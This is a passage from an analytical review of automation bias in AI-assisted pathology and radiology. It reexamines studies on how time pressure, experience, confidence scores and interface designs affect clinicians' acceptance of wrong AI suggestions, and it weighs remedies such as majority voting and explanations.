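The evidence for this shift is uneven. It is strongest for the reliance score, where a paired test across the 28 participants gave p = 0.017, which corresponds to a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.11 for the rise of 0.06. Rosbach and colleagues did not test the change in the other two measures. Based on the published standard errors of 0.04 and 0.05, the slopes differ by about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The difference between the AI weights is probably just as uncertain.

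The countdown could also raise the AI's weight in the regression even if participants didn't rely on the AI more. They appear to have had the countdown on the same ten patches in both rounds, so their first estimates on those patches would have been hurried too. A less accurate first estimate predicts the second one less well, so the regression gives more weight to the AI's value.

The previous section's invented readers, who never look at the AI, show how much this might matter. If their typical errors match the unaided errors with and without the countdown, the AI's weight rises from 0.40 to 0.44 when all their errors are random, and from 0.20 to 0.22 when half of the error variance repeats. That would account for roughly a third to a half of the published rise. The reliance score would rise by only about 0.01, so the increase in that score is harder to explain this way.

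### Whether the mistakes became more severe

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, because the 19 overturned estimates under the countdown were 27.79 points from the reference answer on average, compared with 19.42 for the other 19. They give no significance test, but their first paper reports standard deviations of 20.71 and 17.37, which are enough for a rough one:

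t = (27.79 − 19.42) / √(20.71²/19 + 17.37²/19) = 8.37 / 6.20 ≈ 1.35

A difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 points less severe to 21 points more severe. The interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the 38 estimates as independent even though they came from a few patches.

A few large errors could produce most of the gap. If each of the 19 overturned estimates was off by either 10 or 55 points, the average error would be 19.5 points with four of the larger errors and 26.6 with seven. Large errors depend heavily on the patch, since an estimate on the wrong side of the 25% mark must miss by more when the true value is far from the mark. Three more cases from a patch far above the mark would raise the group's average error substantially, even if participants followed the AI no more closely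 than before.

Rosbach and colleagues attribute this to greater reliance on the AI, since the average reliance score in the overturned cases was 0.65 with the countdown and 0.58 without it. The statistical evidence for this difference is even weaker (t of about 0.75). It is reasonable to predict that hurried pathologists make worse mistakes when the AI misleads them, but these 38 cases barely test that prediction.

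### Experience and confidence

Rosbach and colleagues fitted a second model, this time to predict the reliance score from experience and confidence:

reliance score = 0.51 − 0.06 × experience − 0.03 × unaided confidence + 0.08 × confidence with AI

In the model, experience runs from 0 to 3 (under 5 years, 5 to 10, 10 to 15, and more than 15), and confidence runs from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5. The model predicts a difference in reliance of 0.18 between participants in the lowest and highest experience bands.

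Only two participants had under five years of experience and only three had 10 to 15, so the result depends mostly on comparing the eight who had 5 to 10 years with the 15 who had more than 15. The association is fairly strong for such a small group. An analysis of the 28 participants, rather than their 549 estimates, would still give a p-value of about 0.003. But the group provides little evidence about trainees, who might be the most inclined to defer.

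Greater consistency could also lower experienced pathologists' reliance scores. The hypothetical reader who ignored the AI and whose estimates varied by ten points had an average score of 0.375 when the AI's value was 20 points away. If the estimates varied by only five points, the average would be 0.21. This difference of about 0.17 is almost as large as the one between the lowest and highest experience bands, even though neither hypothetical reader uses the AI. Experienced pathologists may well be more consistent, and the published analysis can't distinguish that from resistance to advice.

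The confidence results are harder to interpret. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that confidence in one's own judgment protects against reliance, because the coefficient for unaided confidence is negative (−0.03, p = 0.050). But that coefficient compares estimates made with the same confidence in the assisted round. If someone is one point more confident in both rounds, the model predicts a reliance score that is 0.05 higher, the sum of the coefficients for unaided (−0.03) and assisted (0.08) confidence. A simpler reading of the two coefficients is that participants moved furthest toward the AI when their confidence had risen most since the first round.

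The direction of causation is also uncertain. Participants rated their confidence after entering each estimate, so the rating may reflect what the AI had displayed. An unsure participant who adopted the AI's value and then felt reassured would have both a high reliance score and high confidence. Average confidence did rise, from 3.30 without AI to 3.64 with it.

The face matching experiment separates the steps better, because participants rated their confidence both before and after seeing the system's answer. When the system was wrong, they switched to its answer in 33% of the trials in which they were initially guessing, 15% of those in which they felt fairly sure, and 7% of those in which they felt certain. Hua and colleagues also found that participants usually became more confident when the system agreed with them. Low confidence may therefore lead people to follow advice, and following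 or matching the advice may then raise their confidence.

The pathology model also leaves out how difficult each patch was and how far the AI's value was from the participant's. Each of these could affect both confidence and the reliance score. The model omits general beliefs about AI too, which Meyer and colleagues had found were associated with reliance.

### When low reliance is the mistake

A low reliance score is good only if the AI's advice is bad. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20% and the AI displays 40%. If the true value is 38%, moving 30% of the way toward the AI's estimate leaves an error of 12 points, while moving 60% of the way leaves an error of 6. If the true value is 22%, the errors are 4 and 10 points. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that experienced pathologists may fail to use accurate advice.

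People can lose a lot of accuracy by rejecting a good system's advice. In the face matching experiment, 78.9% of participants' final answers were correct, but they could have reached 92.3% by accepting every answer from the system. Rieger and Manzey likewise found that people working with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure might help people who rely too little on highly reliable automation.

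That remedy would suit a model that is nearly always right better than one like the tumor cell model, which was very accurate on only about half of the patches. Pathologists using a model like the latter need to tell good suggestions from bad ones. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment seem to have done this to some extent, since they clearly outperformed the inexperienced radiologists only when the suggestion was wrong.

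The model of experience has a single coefficient for good and bad advice, so it can't show whether the pathologists were selective in the same way. An experienced group that ignored half of all suggestions could have the same average score as one that ignored only the wrong ones. Researchers could use the published data to compare the experience bands separately on patches with accurate and inaccurate AI suggestions.

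## Carcinomas missed after wrong suggestions: diagnostic studies of 2025 and 2026

A confidence score might help pathologists tell good suggestions from bad ones. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, displayed one beside each suggested diagnosis while eight pathologists read biopsies of the larynx. The pathologists missed fewer carcinomas with the AI than without it, but the model had also missed more than half of those they still missed. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a larger lung cancer trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*. In 34 readings, the AI wrongly contradicted a diagnosis that the pathologist had got right alone, and the pathologist gave it up in 12 of them. Most of the earlier experiments lack such a figure.

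### Laryngeal biopsies and a confidence score

The lining of the larynx can change from normal tissue to low-grade dysplasia (mildly abnormal growth), high-grade dysplasia and finally invasive carcinoma. No special stain separates these four classes, so pathologists have to rely on the appearance of the cells and tissue alone, and they often disagree. Missing a carcinoma can delay treatment, and longer delays are associated with worse survival.

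Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues trained their model on 1,949 slides from a Paris hospital and used 115 other biopsies from the same hospital for the experiment. Two specialists set the reference answers independently, then met to settle their disagreements. The eight pathologists, from different French hospitals, read all 115 slides with and without AI, at least two weeks apart. The order was random for each pathologist, so in this study's negative consultations the assisted reading may have come first.

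The screen showed the suggested class, a confidence percentage, a label of high or low confidence, and a heatmap that the pathologist could switch on and off. The software calculates the confidence score from the model's probabilities for the four classes by subtracting the second highest from the highest.

| | Normal | Low-grade dysplasia | High-grade dysplasia | Carcinoma | Suggestion | Confidence score |
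|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide A | 2% | 5% | 13% | 80% | Carcinoma | 67% |
| Slide B | 3% | 9% | 46% | 42% | High-grade dysplasia | 4% |

The 4% for slide B means that the model gave another class almost the same probability, not that the suggestion has a 4% chance of being right. A pathologist who sees only "high-grade dysplasia, 4%" doesn't learn that the other class was carcinoma, which is the most important thing to know about this slide.

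### Fewer missed carcinomas overall

Average sensitivity for carcinoma rose from 0.827 without AI to 0.888 with it. Thirty-nine of the slides showed carcinoma, so the eight pathologists made 312 readings of carcinoma slides both with and without AI. They missed the carcinoma in about 54 readings without AI and 35 with it. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues used a one-sided test (p = 0.029). A two-sided test would give about 0.06, so the improvement is likely but not certain.

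Their abstract also states that assisted pathologists were more accurate for high-grade dysplasia, but this is in comparison with the model working alone (0.803 against 0.774, p = 0.003). The same pathologists scored 0.788 without AI, and their gain with it could easily be chance (p = 0.119).

The high-grade slides are still informative because the model did badly on them. Its published sensitivity of 0.414 corresponds to 12 of 29 slides, so the pathologists received a wrong suggestion on the other 17. Yet their sensitivity was almost the same with AI (0.612) as without it (0.608). If they had accepted every suggestion, it would have fallen to 0.414. Some negative consultations could still have occurred without changing the average much.

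The model was wrong on 41 of the 115 slides, according to its published results for the four classes, so 328 assisted readings included a wrong suggestion. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues looked for overturned diagnoses only among the carcinomas, where mistakes do the most harm.

### The six carcinomas the model missed

Pathologists using AI missed 35 carcinomas. The model also missed 19 of these, all on six slides that each had a low confidence score. Some of these slides had tissue that was crushed or cut at a misleading angle, and one showed carcinoma growing beneath a normal surface.

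The model's sensitivity of 0.846 means that it found 33 of the 39 carcinomas, so these six must be all the ones it missed. Every pathologist read every slide, so they saw a wrong suggestion in 48 carcinoma readings, and they missed the carcinoma in 19 of them (40%). On the 33 slides where the model found the carcinoma, they missed it in 16 of 264 readings (6%).

The AI can't have induced most of the 19 shared misses that Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues call "induced errors." They report that pathologists had found the carcinoma unaided on four of the six slides, and add "5 slides reviewed," which probably means five readings. In the other 14 readings, the pathologist missed the carcinoma both with and without the AI.

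Five negative consultations are 1.6% of all 312 carcinoma readings and 10% of the 48 with a wrong suggestion. At most 34 of those 48 readings can have been correct without AI, because 29 were correct with AI and pathologists overturned five other correct readings. Pathologists therefore overturned at least 15% of their correct unaided readings, and more if some of the 29 were corrections of an unaided mistake.

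The unaided figures in the next table are calculated from the published sensitivities, assuming there were no such corrections on the six slides.

| | Readings | Missed without AI | Missed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinomas the model found | 264 | 40 | 16 |
| Carcinomas the model missed | 48 | 14 | 19 |
| All carcinomas | 312 | 54 | 35 |

On this assumption, the AI prevented 24 misses and added five. Any corrections would reduce the harm, and five would cancel it out. Random changes of mind could also account for some of the five added misses.

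The paper's counts of missed carcinomas differ by one. It describes 19 shared misses and "15 other slides" that the model correctly labeled as carcinoma but the pathologists called high-grade dysplasia, which makes 34 rather than 35. The sensitivity of 0.888 matches 35, so one of the two counts is probably one too low. The table above assumes that the 15 should be 16.

In 12 of those 15 readings, the correct suggestion also had a high confidence score. The pathologists therefore missed almost as many carcinomas when they disagreed with a correct suggestion as when the suggestion was wrong.

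### What specialists and other readers did

Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues conclude that experienced pathologists considered the wrong suggestions without following them uncritically, while less experienced ones relied on them and ignored the low confidence scores. They illustrate this with four pathologists who missed carcinomas.

| Pathologist | AI's suggestion | Pathologist's diagnosis with AI |
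|---|---|---|
| Head and neck specialist, community practice | High-grade dysplasia | High-grade dysplasia |
| Head and neck specialist, academic practice | Low-grade dysplasia | High-grade dysplasia |
| Recently certified | Low-grade dysplasia or normal | Same as the AI |
| Community pathologist, not a head and neck specialist | Low-grade dysplasia or normal | Same as the AI |

The specialists' mistakes were less serious, since doctors treat high-grade dysplasia and follow the patient closely, whereas a patient with a "normal" biopsy may go home. But the first specialist accepted the AI's class just as the two non-specialists did, and the mistake was milder only because the AI's suggestion was milder. Of the four, only the academic specialist visibly resisted the suggestion.

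The context suggests that these examples come from the five overturned readings. If so, head and neck specialists made at least two of the five errors. Three of the eight pathologists were such specialists, so they would also have made about two if the errors were spread evenly among the eight.

The experience categories are also unclear. The paper lists two newly certified pathologists and five experienced ones, which accounts for only seven of the eight participants. A reference to residents suggests that the eighth may have been in training. The community pathologist in the last row appears to be one of the five experienced pathologists, but the paper counts this person among the less experienced. With so few errors and such uncertain groups, the study can't show whether experience protects pathologists from wrong suggestions.

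### False carcinoma calls

The pathologists seem to have resisted some wrong suggestions. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues write that the model labeled three high-grade dysplasias as carcinoma, two with high confidence, and that the pathologists corrected all three. It may be easier to reject a false carcinoma call than to find a carcinoma the model missed, because the pathologist can look for invading tumor cells and see that there are none.

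However, the published performance figures imply six false carcinoma calls, not three. The model's positive predictive value for carcinoma, the share of its carcinoma calls that were right, was 0.846. It found 33 carcinomas, so it must have made 39 carcinoma calls (33 / 39 = 0.846), six of them wrong. Its specificity of 0.921 also implies six false calls, since it corresponds to 70 of the 76 slides without carcinoma.

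It is unclear what the pathologists did with the other three. They wrongly diagnosed carcinoma in about 32 readings with AI, compared with about 36 without it. Some of the 32 errors may have followed a wrong suggestion from the model.

### Whether the confidence score helped

When the model's confidence was high, the pathologists' agreement with the reference answers rose from a weighted kappa of 0.731 without AI to 0.809 with it (p = 0.018). When the model's confidence was low, agreement barely changed, from 0.522 to 0.533. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues conclude that the confidence score guided the pathologists.

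The same pattern could appear if nobody had looked at the confidence score. A model's confident suggestions are usually right more often, so pathologists who gave every suggestion equal weight would also improve most on the slides with confident suggestions. To measure the score's effect, researchers would have to show another group the same suggestions without it. The experiment also cannot show that less experienced pathologists ignored the score, because they might have followed even more wrong suggestions without it. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues propose making low confidence more conspicuous, for example with a pop-up alert, but did not test this.

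In the lung cancer trial, Guo and colleagues recorded their model's confidence, measured as the probability of the most likely class, but did not display it. They later sorted the 658 cases into three groups by confidence. All 15 wrong suggestions fell in the low-confidence group, which contained 242 cases. A low-confidence warning would therefore have covered every mistake, but also 227 correct suggestions. Pathologists who learned to dismiss low-confidence suggestions would have rejected about 15 correct ones for every wrong one.

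### A lung cancer trial with a full count

The eight pathologists in the lung cancer trial worked at Nanfang Hospital in Guangzhou, which had also supplied training cases for the model. They read the 658 cases with and without AI, four weeks apart and in random order, with no time limit. They had to distinguish primary lung tumors from metastases (tumors that had spread from elsewhere), benign from malignant tissue in samples frozen during surgery, and one common type of lung cancer from another. Their fourth task was to identify the organ where a tumor had started. The AI displayed only a suggested diagnosis.

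In a study by Guo and colleagues, pathologists' accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7% with AI assistance over 5,264 pairs of readings. The model was right 97.7% of the time, so the pathologists saw a wrong suggestion in only 120 assisted readings, and the study reports the outcome of each.

| | Right with AI | Wrong with AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 22 | 12 | 34 |
| Wrong without AI | 4 | 82 | 86 |
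| Total | 26 | 94 | 120 |

The 12 negative consultations are 0.2% of all assisted readings, 10% of those with a wrong suggestion, and 35% of those in which the pathologist had been right alone. The 95% confidence interval for the last figure would be about 21% to 52% if the readings were independent, but they come from only 15 cases.

Guo and colleagues also report that the final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong suggestion in 93 of the 120 readings (77.5%). This is weak evidence of widespread automation bias, because in 81 of those 93 readings the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. Three of the four tasks had only two possible answers, so any wrong answer in those tasks matched the wrong suggestion.

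The cases with wrong AI suggestions in the lung trial were very difficult. The pathologists got 28% of them right alone, compared with 83% of all cases. With the AI's wrong suggestion they got 22% right. In the French study, pathologists were right in 60% of the carcinoma readings with a wrong suggestion, and in the liver cancer experiment by Kiani and colleagues they were right in 57%. Most of the gap between the lung trial and these two studies was there before the lung trial's pathologists saw the AI, so their lower figure doesn't mean that they were more gullible.

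The table also makes it possible to check whether the changes of mind could be random, which the published results on tumor cell percentage did not. Random changes should go about equally in both directions, but four were to right answers and 12 to wrong ones. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time, even if the readings were independent. The wrong suggestions probably did some harm, and the best estimate is a net loss of eight correct diagnoses.

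Correct suggestions had a much larger effect. In 797 readings, the suggestion was right and the pathologist had been wrong without AI. With AI, the pathologists corrected 473 of these readings (59%) and were still wrong in 324. Those 324 were about three quarters of the 438 mistakes they made with AI, while the 12 negative consultations were less than 3%. With this model, pathologists would have avoided far more mistakes by accepting more of its correct suggestions than by rejecting more of its wrong ones.

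That balance depends on the model being right on almost all of these cases. On a related task with surgical tissue, the model's AUC was 0.09 and 0.12 lower at two other hospitals than in the internal test. AUC measures how well a model separates two classes, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. If a model were wrong in 15% of readings and the pathologists overturned a correct diagnosis in 10% of those, as in the trial, negative consultations would rise from 0.2% to 1.5% of all readings.

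### New errors that the AI may not have caused

Two other experiments from 2026 report how often pathologists went from right to wrong, but not whether the AI's suggestion was wrong in those cases. In *A Deployment-Friendly Foundational Framework for Efficient Computational Pathology* (2026), four pathologists classified 120 lung tumors as primary or metastatic, with and without AI.

| Pathologist | Correct without AI | Correct with AI | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
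|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior 1 | 94 | 110 | 25 | 9 |
| Junior 2 | 92 | 111 | 27 | 8 |
| Senior 1 | 111 | 117 | 8 | 2 |
| Senior 2 | 113 | 118 | 7 | 2 |

The juniors changed 17 of their 186 correct diagnoses to wrong ones (9%), and the seniors changed four of 224 (2%). Junior pathologists may be more prone to automation bias, or they may just be less consistent. In the trial by Guo and colleagues, pathologists went from right to wrong in 32 readings, and in 20 of those the AI had suggested the correct diagnosis. The 21 changes in the smaller experiment may also include many that were not caused by a wrong suggestion.

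*A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) has the same gap. Eight pathologists read 239 breast cancer cases with and without an AI that displayed a probability and a heatmap. Their average balanced accuracy, which gives each diagnostic class equal weight, rose from 0.885 to 0.951 with AI. On 100 frozen samples from surgery, the pathologists corrected mistakes in 8.7% of readings and made new ones in 2.1%, or about 17 of 800.

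The model's balanced accuracy on those samples was 0.955, so it was probably wrong on four or five of them, which means 30 to 40 readings included a wrong suggestion. The pathologists often gave up correct diagnoses after wrong suggestions if all 17 new errors were among those readings, but rarely if only a few were. The model made no mistakes on the 100 biopsies in the same study, so that task could not reveal automation bias.

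### Planted errors in other specialties

None of these pathology experiments deliberately included wrong suggestions. *Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists’ judgments in glaucoma* did, using a simulated AI that gave intentionally wrong results 30% of the time. Each wrong result was one step off on a four-step scale from no glaucoma to severe glaucoma. The classes of laryngeal tissue form a similar scale, so researchers could add errors in the same way, including on easy slides where a real model would seldom fail.

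*Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026) also compared right and wrong advice, but its abstract mentions no pathologists. In the study, 223 physicians and nurses judged from images of wounds whether moisture had damaged the skin. Correct advice was associated with ten times the odds of a correct decision, a larger effect than that of experience, qualifications or skill without AI. Trust in AI had no significant effect on accuracy.

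## Designs and training meant to reduce uncritical acceptance

Researchers and trade journals recommend many ways to make pathologists check AI suggestions more carefully, but only a few experiments have tested them on pathologists given wrong suggestions. The best-tested remedy is a majority vote. *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that groups of three AI-assisted readers kept correct answers more often than single readers when the AI was wrong, but voting took three times as much reading time. The evidence on most other remedies comes from radiology or outside medicine, and much of it is discouraging.

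### Why good advice has to count too

Designs and training that make pathologists more skeptical of AI can also make them reject correct suggestions. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 readings where the AI is wrong in 100, more skeptical pathologists might catch more of those errors but also reject some of the 900 correct suggestions.

| Invented example | Correct without the remedy | Correct with the remedy |
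|---|---|---|
| 900 readings with a correct suggestion | 855 (95%) | 828 (92%) |
| 100 readings with a wrong suggestion | 50 (50%) | 65 (65%) |
| All 1,000 readings | 905 | 893 |

The remedy prevents 15 mistakes for every 100 wrong suggestions but causes three for every 100 correct ones, so it reduces mistakes overall only if more than one suggestion in six is wrong. In the laboratory, where one in ten is wrong, it would add a net 12 mistakes per 1,000 readings. An experiment that used only wrong suggestions would show 15 fewer mistakes per 100 readings, making the remedy look successful.

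When a model is very accurate, a remedy for uncritical acceptance can do net harm if it makes pathologists reject even a small share of the correct suggestions. In the lung cancer trial by Guo and colleagues, pathologists corrected 473 mistakes when the AI was right and gave up 12 correct diagnoses when it was wrong. A remedy that prevented six of those 12 errors but lost seven of the 473 corrections would result in one more error overall. A hospital might still want it if the six errors it prevented were missed cancers and the seven it added were minor.

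### Majority votes

Gu and colleagues studied the search for mitoses, or dividing cells. Pathologists count them to grade many tumors, but they are small and scarce, and other cells can look like them. The 32 participants, from ten US medical centers, were 12 specialists in brain pathology, six general pathologists, ten residents and four medical students. They marked mitoses in 48 images of meningiomas, a type of brain tumor, first alone and then, after a three-month break, with a model that drew boxes around suspected mitoses. Three doctors had set the reference answers using an antibody stain that marks dividing cells.

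Gu and colleagues simulated the votes on a computer. They drew groups of participants at random and kept a mark if more than half of the group had made it. They excluded three of the 32 participants because they had hardly switched the AI on.

| | One reader with AI | Vote of three | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept a correct first answer when the AI was wrong | 73.5% | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| Corrected a wrong first answer when the AI was right | 77.9% | 85.2% | 87.8% |
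| Precision (share of marks that were real mitoses) | 82.4% | 90.2% | 93.4% |
| Recall (share of real mitoses found) | 81.7% | 84.3% | 85.0% |

For the votes, the "first answer" is the vote of the same group without AI.

When a single reader had the correct answer and the AI was wrong, the reader gave up that answer in 26.5% of cases (first row). This is the same kind of measure as the 35% in the lung cancer trial, and it also includes changes of mind that the AI didn't cause. Voting improved both of the first two rows, so it increased resistance to bad advice without reducing the use of good advice.

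Voting works because the group accepts a wrong suggestion only if most of its members do. If 30% of pathologists would accept a particular false mark, a majority vote of three would accept it about 22% of the time. If 60% would accept it, voting raises the rate slightly, to 65%. Gu and colleagues found that most of the AI's false marks were accepted by fewer than half of the participants.

The size of the benefit is doubtful. If three readers independently gave up correct answers at a rate of 26.5%, a majority of them would do so in about 17% of cases, but the published figure for votes of three is 3.6%. Voting alone can't explain that drop, so the 26.5% and 3.6% figures probably describe different mixes of cells. The p-values are also too low, because the 100 simulated groups of each size shared the same few members. Even so, the gain in precision was significant only for groups of five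 or more, and the gain in recall was never significant.

The model alone had 96.1% precision and 84.1% recall. Accepting all of its marks would therefore have worked at least as well on these images as having three pathologists vote. Voting would help more with a less accurate model, as long as the model's mistakes did not fool most of the pathologists at once.

Participants took about 23 minutes on average to examine the 48 images with AI, so a vote among three pathologists would take about 69 minutes of their combined time, not counting any delay in coordinating them. Gu and colleagues suggest using three readers when both the AI and the pathologists are confident, and larger groups for harder cases.

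### Explanations and the explainability paradox

Heatmaps and similar displays are meant to help a pathologist judge whether to trust an AI output. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*, a review from October 2026, gives the example of a model predicting a high-risk tumor. The prediction is plausible if the heatmap highlights poorly differentiated tumor cells, but if it highlights a tissue fold or a scanner flaw, the model may have learned the wrong thing. Casu's article in *The Pathologist* recommends five strategies against automation bias, starting with explanations of this kind.

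A display meant to expose the AI's mistakes may also make them more convincing, as the example cells in the tumor cell percentage experiment may have done. In *Explainability and causability in digital pathology*, Plass, Kargl and colleagues (2023) warn that ambiguous explanations can feed confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. They add that different methods of computing a heatmap often produce different maps for the same image, and a pathologist has no easy way of knowing this.

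Many pathologists may not look at explanations. In the mitosis experiment, participants could right-click on any of the AI's boxes to open a card with a heatmap, a confidence level, the likely stage of cell division and ten similar cells. On average, they opened the cards for 14.5% of the boxes and looked at each for about four seconds. Fourteen of the 29 participants never opened one. Everyone had access to the cards, so the experiment can't show whether they prevented mistakes.

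Effort may be why so few people used the explanations. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task unaided. A pathologist can judge a single cell at a glance, which is probably faster than studying four displays about it. Explanations should help more with tumor cell percentages, because looking for mislabeled cells under colored dots is quicker than counting hundreds of cells.

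Evidence comparing readers with and without explanations has to come from other specialties. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) had 92 radiologists rate 15 mammograms in two experiments. There was one suggestion for each breast, and 8 of the 30 were deliberately wrong. In one experiment, some radiologists saw only the suggestion, some could also open a heatmap, and some could open both a heatmap and a list of features such as the shape and density of a mass. Radiologists tended to follow both correct and incorrect suggestions whichever version they had. A senior radiologist drew the heatmaps by hand, so they may have been more or less persuasive than a real model's.

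A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with AI, and 88.5% with AI and a heatmap. The heatmap added less than one percentage point, and the neurosurgeons had to spend time on it. Of the decisions they changed because of the explanation, 31% changed for the worse.

### A box on the X-ray and a note in the file

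A simpler display did better in chest radiology. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read 90 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer, four times. They read them first without AI, then three times with results from a supposed AI program, which the researchers had made wrong in 12 cases. In the last reading, the program also drew a box around any region it flagged as suspicious.

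| Cases with a wrong AI result | No AI | AI without a box | AI with a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed (4 cases) | 2.7% | 33.0% | 20.7% |
| False alarms (8 cases) | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% |

Radiologists missed fewer cancers with the box (p = 0.04). They also raised fewer false alarms, but that drop could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). When the AI was right about a cancer, they caught more with the box than without it. The box therefore seems to be a rare remedy that keeps the benefit of good advice.

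The evidence is thin, however. The analysis covers five radiologists and four missed-cancer cases, or 20 readings per condition, so the drop from 33.0% to 20.7% amounts to two or three readings. The reading with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had seen the same X-rays three times. The effect is also indirect, because the program drew no box when it missed a cancer. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved the radiologists effort, which they could spend on X-rays without boxes.

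The same experiment tested whether keeping a record of the AI's result affects radiologists' errors. In one of the readings without boxes, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's results would not be saved. The false alarm rate was 80.5%, compared with 86.0% when they believed the results would stay in the patient's file (p = 0.03). Missed cancers also fell, but not significantly. Bernstein and colleagues think that radiologists hesitate to contradict an AI when a record of the disagreement could be used against them.

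The difference in false alarms is only about two of 40 readings. If it is real, it creates a problem for another of Casu's recommendations, that hospitals regularly review cases where the pathologist and the AI disagreed and establish who was right, because this requires keeping the AI's output. A hospital could reduce the pressure by keeping such reviews separate from any assessment of individual pathologists, though Bernstein and colleagues did not test that.

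### Recording a judgment first

Casu also recommends that pathologists record their own diagnosis before the software reveals its suggestion. Committing to an answer first is meant to make them compare the suggestion with their own reasoning instead of starting from it. Casu calls this one of the "most powerful" changes to a workflow, but later calls it "a plausible strategy". The second description is better supported, because Casu gives no test of the change.

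None of the pathology experiments described so far compares this order with showing the AI from the start. In other specialties, people who recorded an answer first still gave up correct ones, as the radiologists in Pesapane and colleagues' mammography experiment did. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography experiment, participants interpreted images before and after seeing AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Among students, it rose by 13.0 points and fell by 9.6. These figures do not show whether accuracy would have fallen further if participants had seen the AI feedback from the start.

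Recording an answer first may also make people too reluctant to change it. Gu and colleagues warn that measures of this kind could lead doctors to reject correct suggestions, and cite *Who Goes First?*, a 2022 paper on clinical imaging by Fogliato and colleagues. Recording an answer first also doesn't protect against false confirmation, because the AI may make the same mistake the pathologist has just recorded.

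The remedy also takes time, because the pathologist has to enter a diagnosis before getting any help, and a heatmap can no longer speed up the first search of the slide. Outside medicine, *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) reports that participants who had to write their own text before seeing the AI's version found this too much work, and relied on the AI more when they no longer had to. The requirement also did not offset the harm from false AI text. Choosing a diagnosis from a short list is much less work than writing, so pathologists may not react in the same way. The paper recommends asking for a first answer only when the AI is not highly confident.

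### Other kinds of cognitive forcing

Recording a judgment first is one form of cognitive forcing, which makes users reason for themselves before they can accept advice. Other forms include checklists, a required pause before a diagnosis, and a rule that the doctor must name an alternative. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted writing, reviews earlier research in which such measures reduced overreliance, though the most effective ones tended to frustrate people most.

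Designs and training meant to reduce uncritical acceptance don't always work. *AI Watchdog* describes a psychiatry test in which 373 participants were given AI recommendations when judging patients' risk of violence. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce automation bias, especially among participants who least enjoyed thinking hard. This is a serious limitation because hospitals would presumably most want to slow those people down.

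Rosbach and colleagues propose testing cognitive forcing in pathology, particularly under time pressure, but have not yet done so. The mitosis experiment included a mild, voluntary version of this, because participants could switch the AI's boxes on and off. Eight of the 29 kept them off most of the time, turning them on briefly in each image. Gu and colleagues liken this habit to cognitive forcing, but do not report whether these eight accepted fewer wrong suggestions than the others. A voluntary switch also lets users forgo the AI's help. The three participants whom the researchers excluded left the AI off for more than 45 of the 48 images, so they gained almost nothing from its correct suggestions.

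### Warnings about low confidence

Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues propose a pop-up alert. Such a warning could limit the extra effort to cases where the AI is more likely to be wrong. Casu suggests labeling suggestions "for review" instead of "confirmed" and prompting pathologists to check when they and the AI disagree. Casu writes that such changes can materially reduce uncritical acceptance, but cites no experiment showing this.

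The main drawback of low-confidence alerts is alarm fatigue, the habit of dismissing warnings because most are unnecessary. In the lung cancer trial, about 15 of every 16 such alerts would have been unnecessary. A stricter cutoff would produce fewer alerts but might miss some mistakes.

Alerts also don't help with mistakes that the model makes with high confidence. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) includes a small test of this with five medical experts and images of blood cells. Each expert saw nine predictions with uncertainty scores: three correct with low uncertainty, three wrong with high uncertainty, and three wrong with low uncertainty. The experts agreed with the wrong predictions in 12 of 30 answers.

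The paper concludes that uncertainty scores alone are not enough to prevent overreliance. That may be true, but half of the wrong predictions had low uncertainty scores, and the paper does not break down the 12 answers by score. If most of them followed low uncertainty scores, the experts used the scores sensibly and were misled by them. The study also did not compare these experts with others who saw no scores.

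The experts then saw a second display, which highlighted the parts of the cell that made the model uncertain. It tended to lower their confidence in wrong predictions with high uncertainty and raise it in correct ones. For wrong predictions with low uncertainty, the effect was mixed. In four answers, experts became more confident in a wrong prediction because they had also been unsure about the highlighted parts. This resembles false confirmation, except that the expert and the model agreed on what was uncertain. The test recorded only changes in confidence, so it does not show whether the display would have changed any diagnosis.

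### Training on AI errors

Most training proposals are still untested in pathology. Casu recommends exercises with cases in which the AI is demonstrably wrong. In their 2025 paper, Rosbach and colleagues suggest courses, videos and simulation games about cognitive bias. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues note that France introduced a mandatory AI course in 2023, but that it includes no specific teaching on overreliance.

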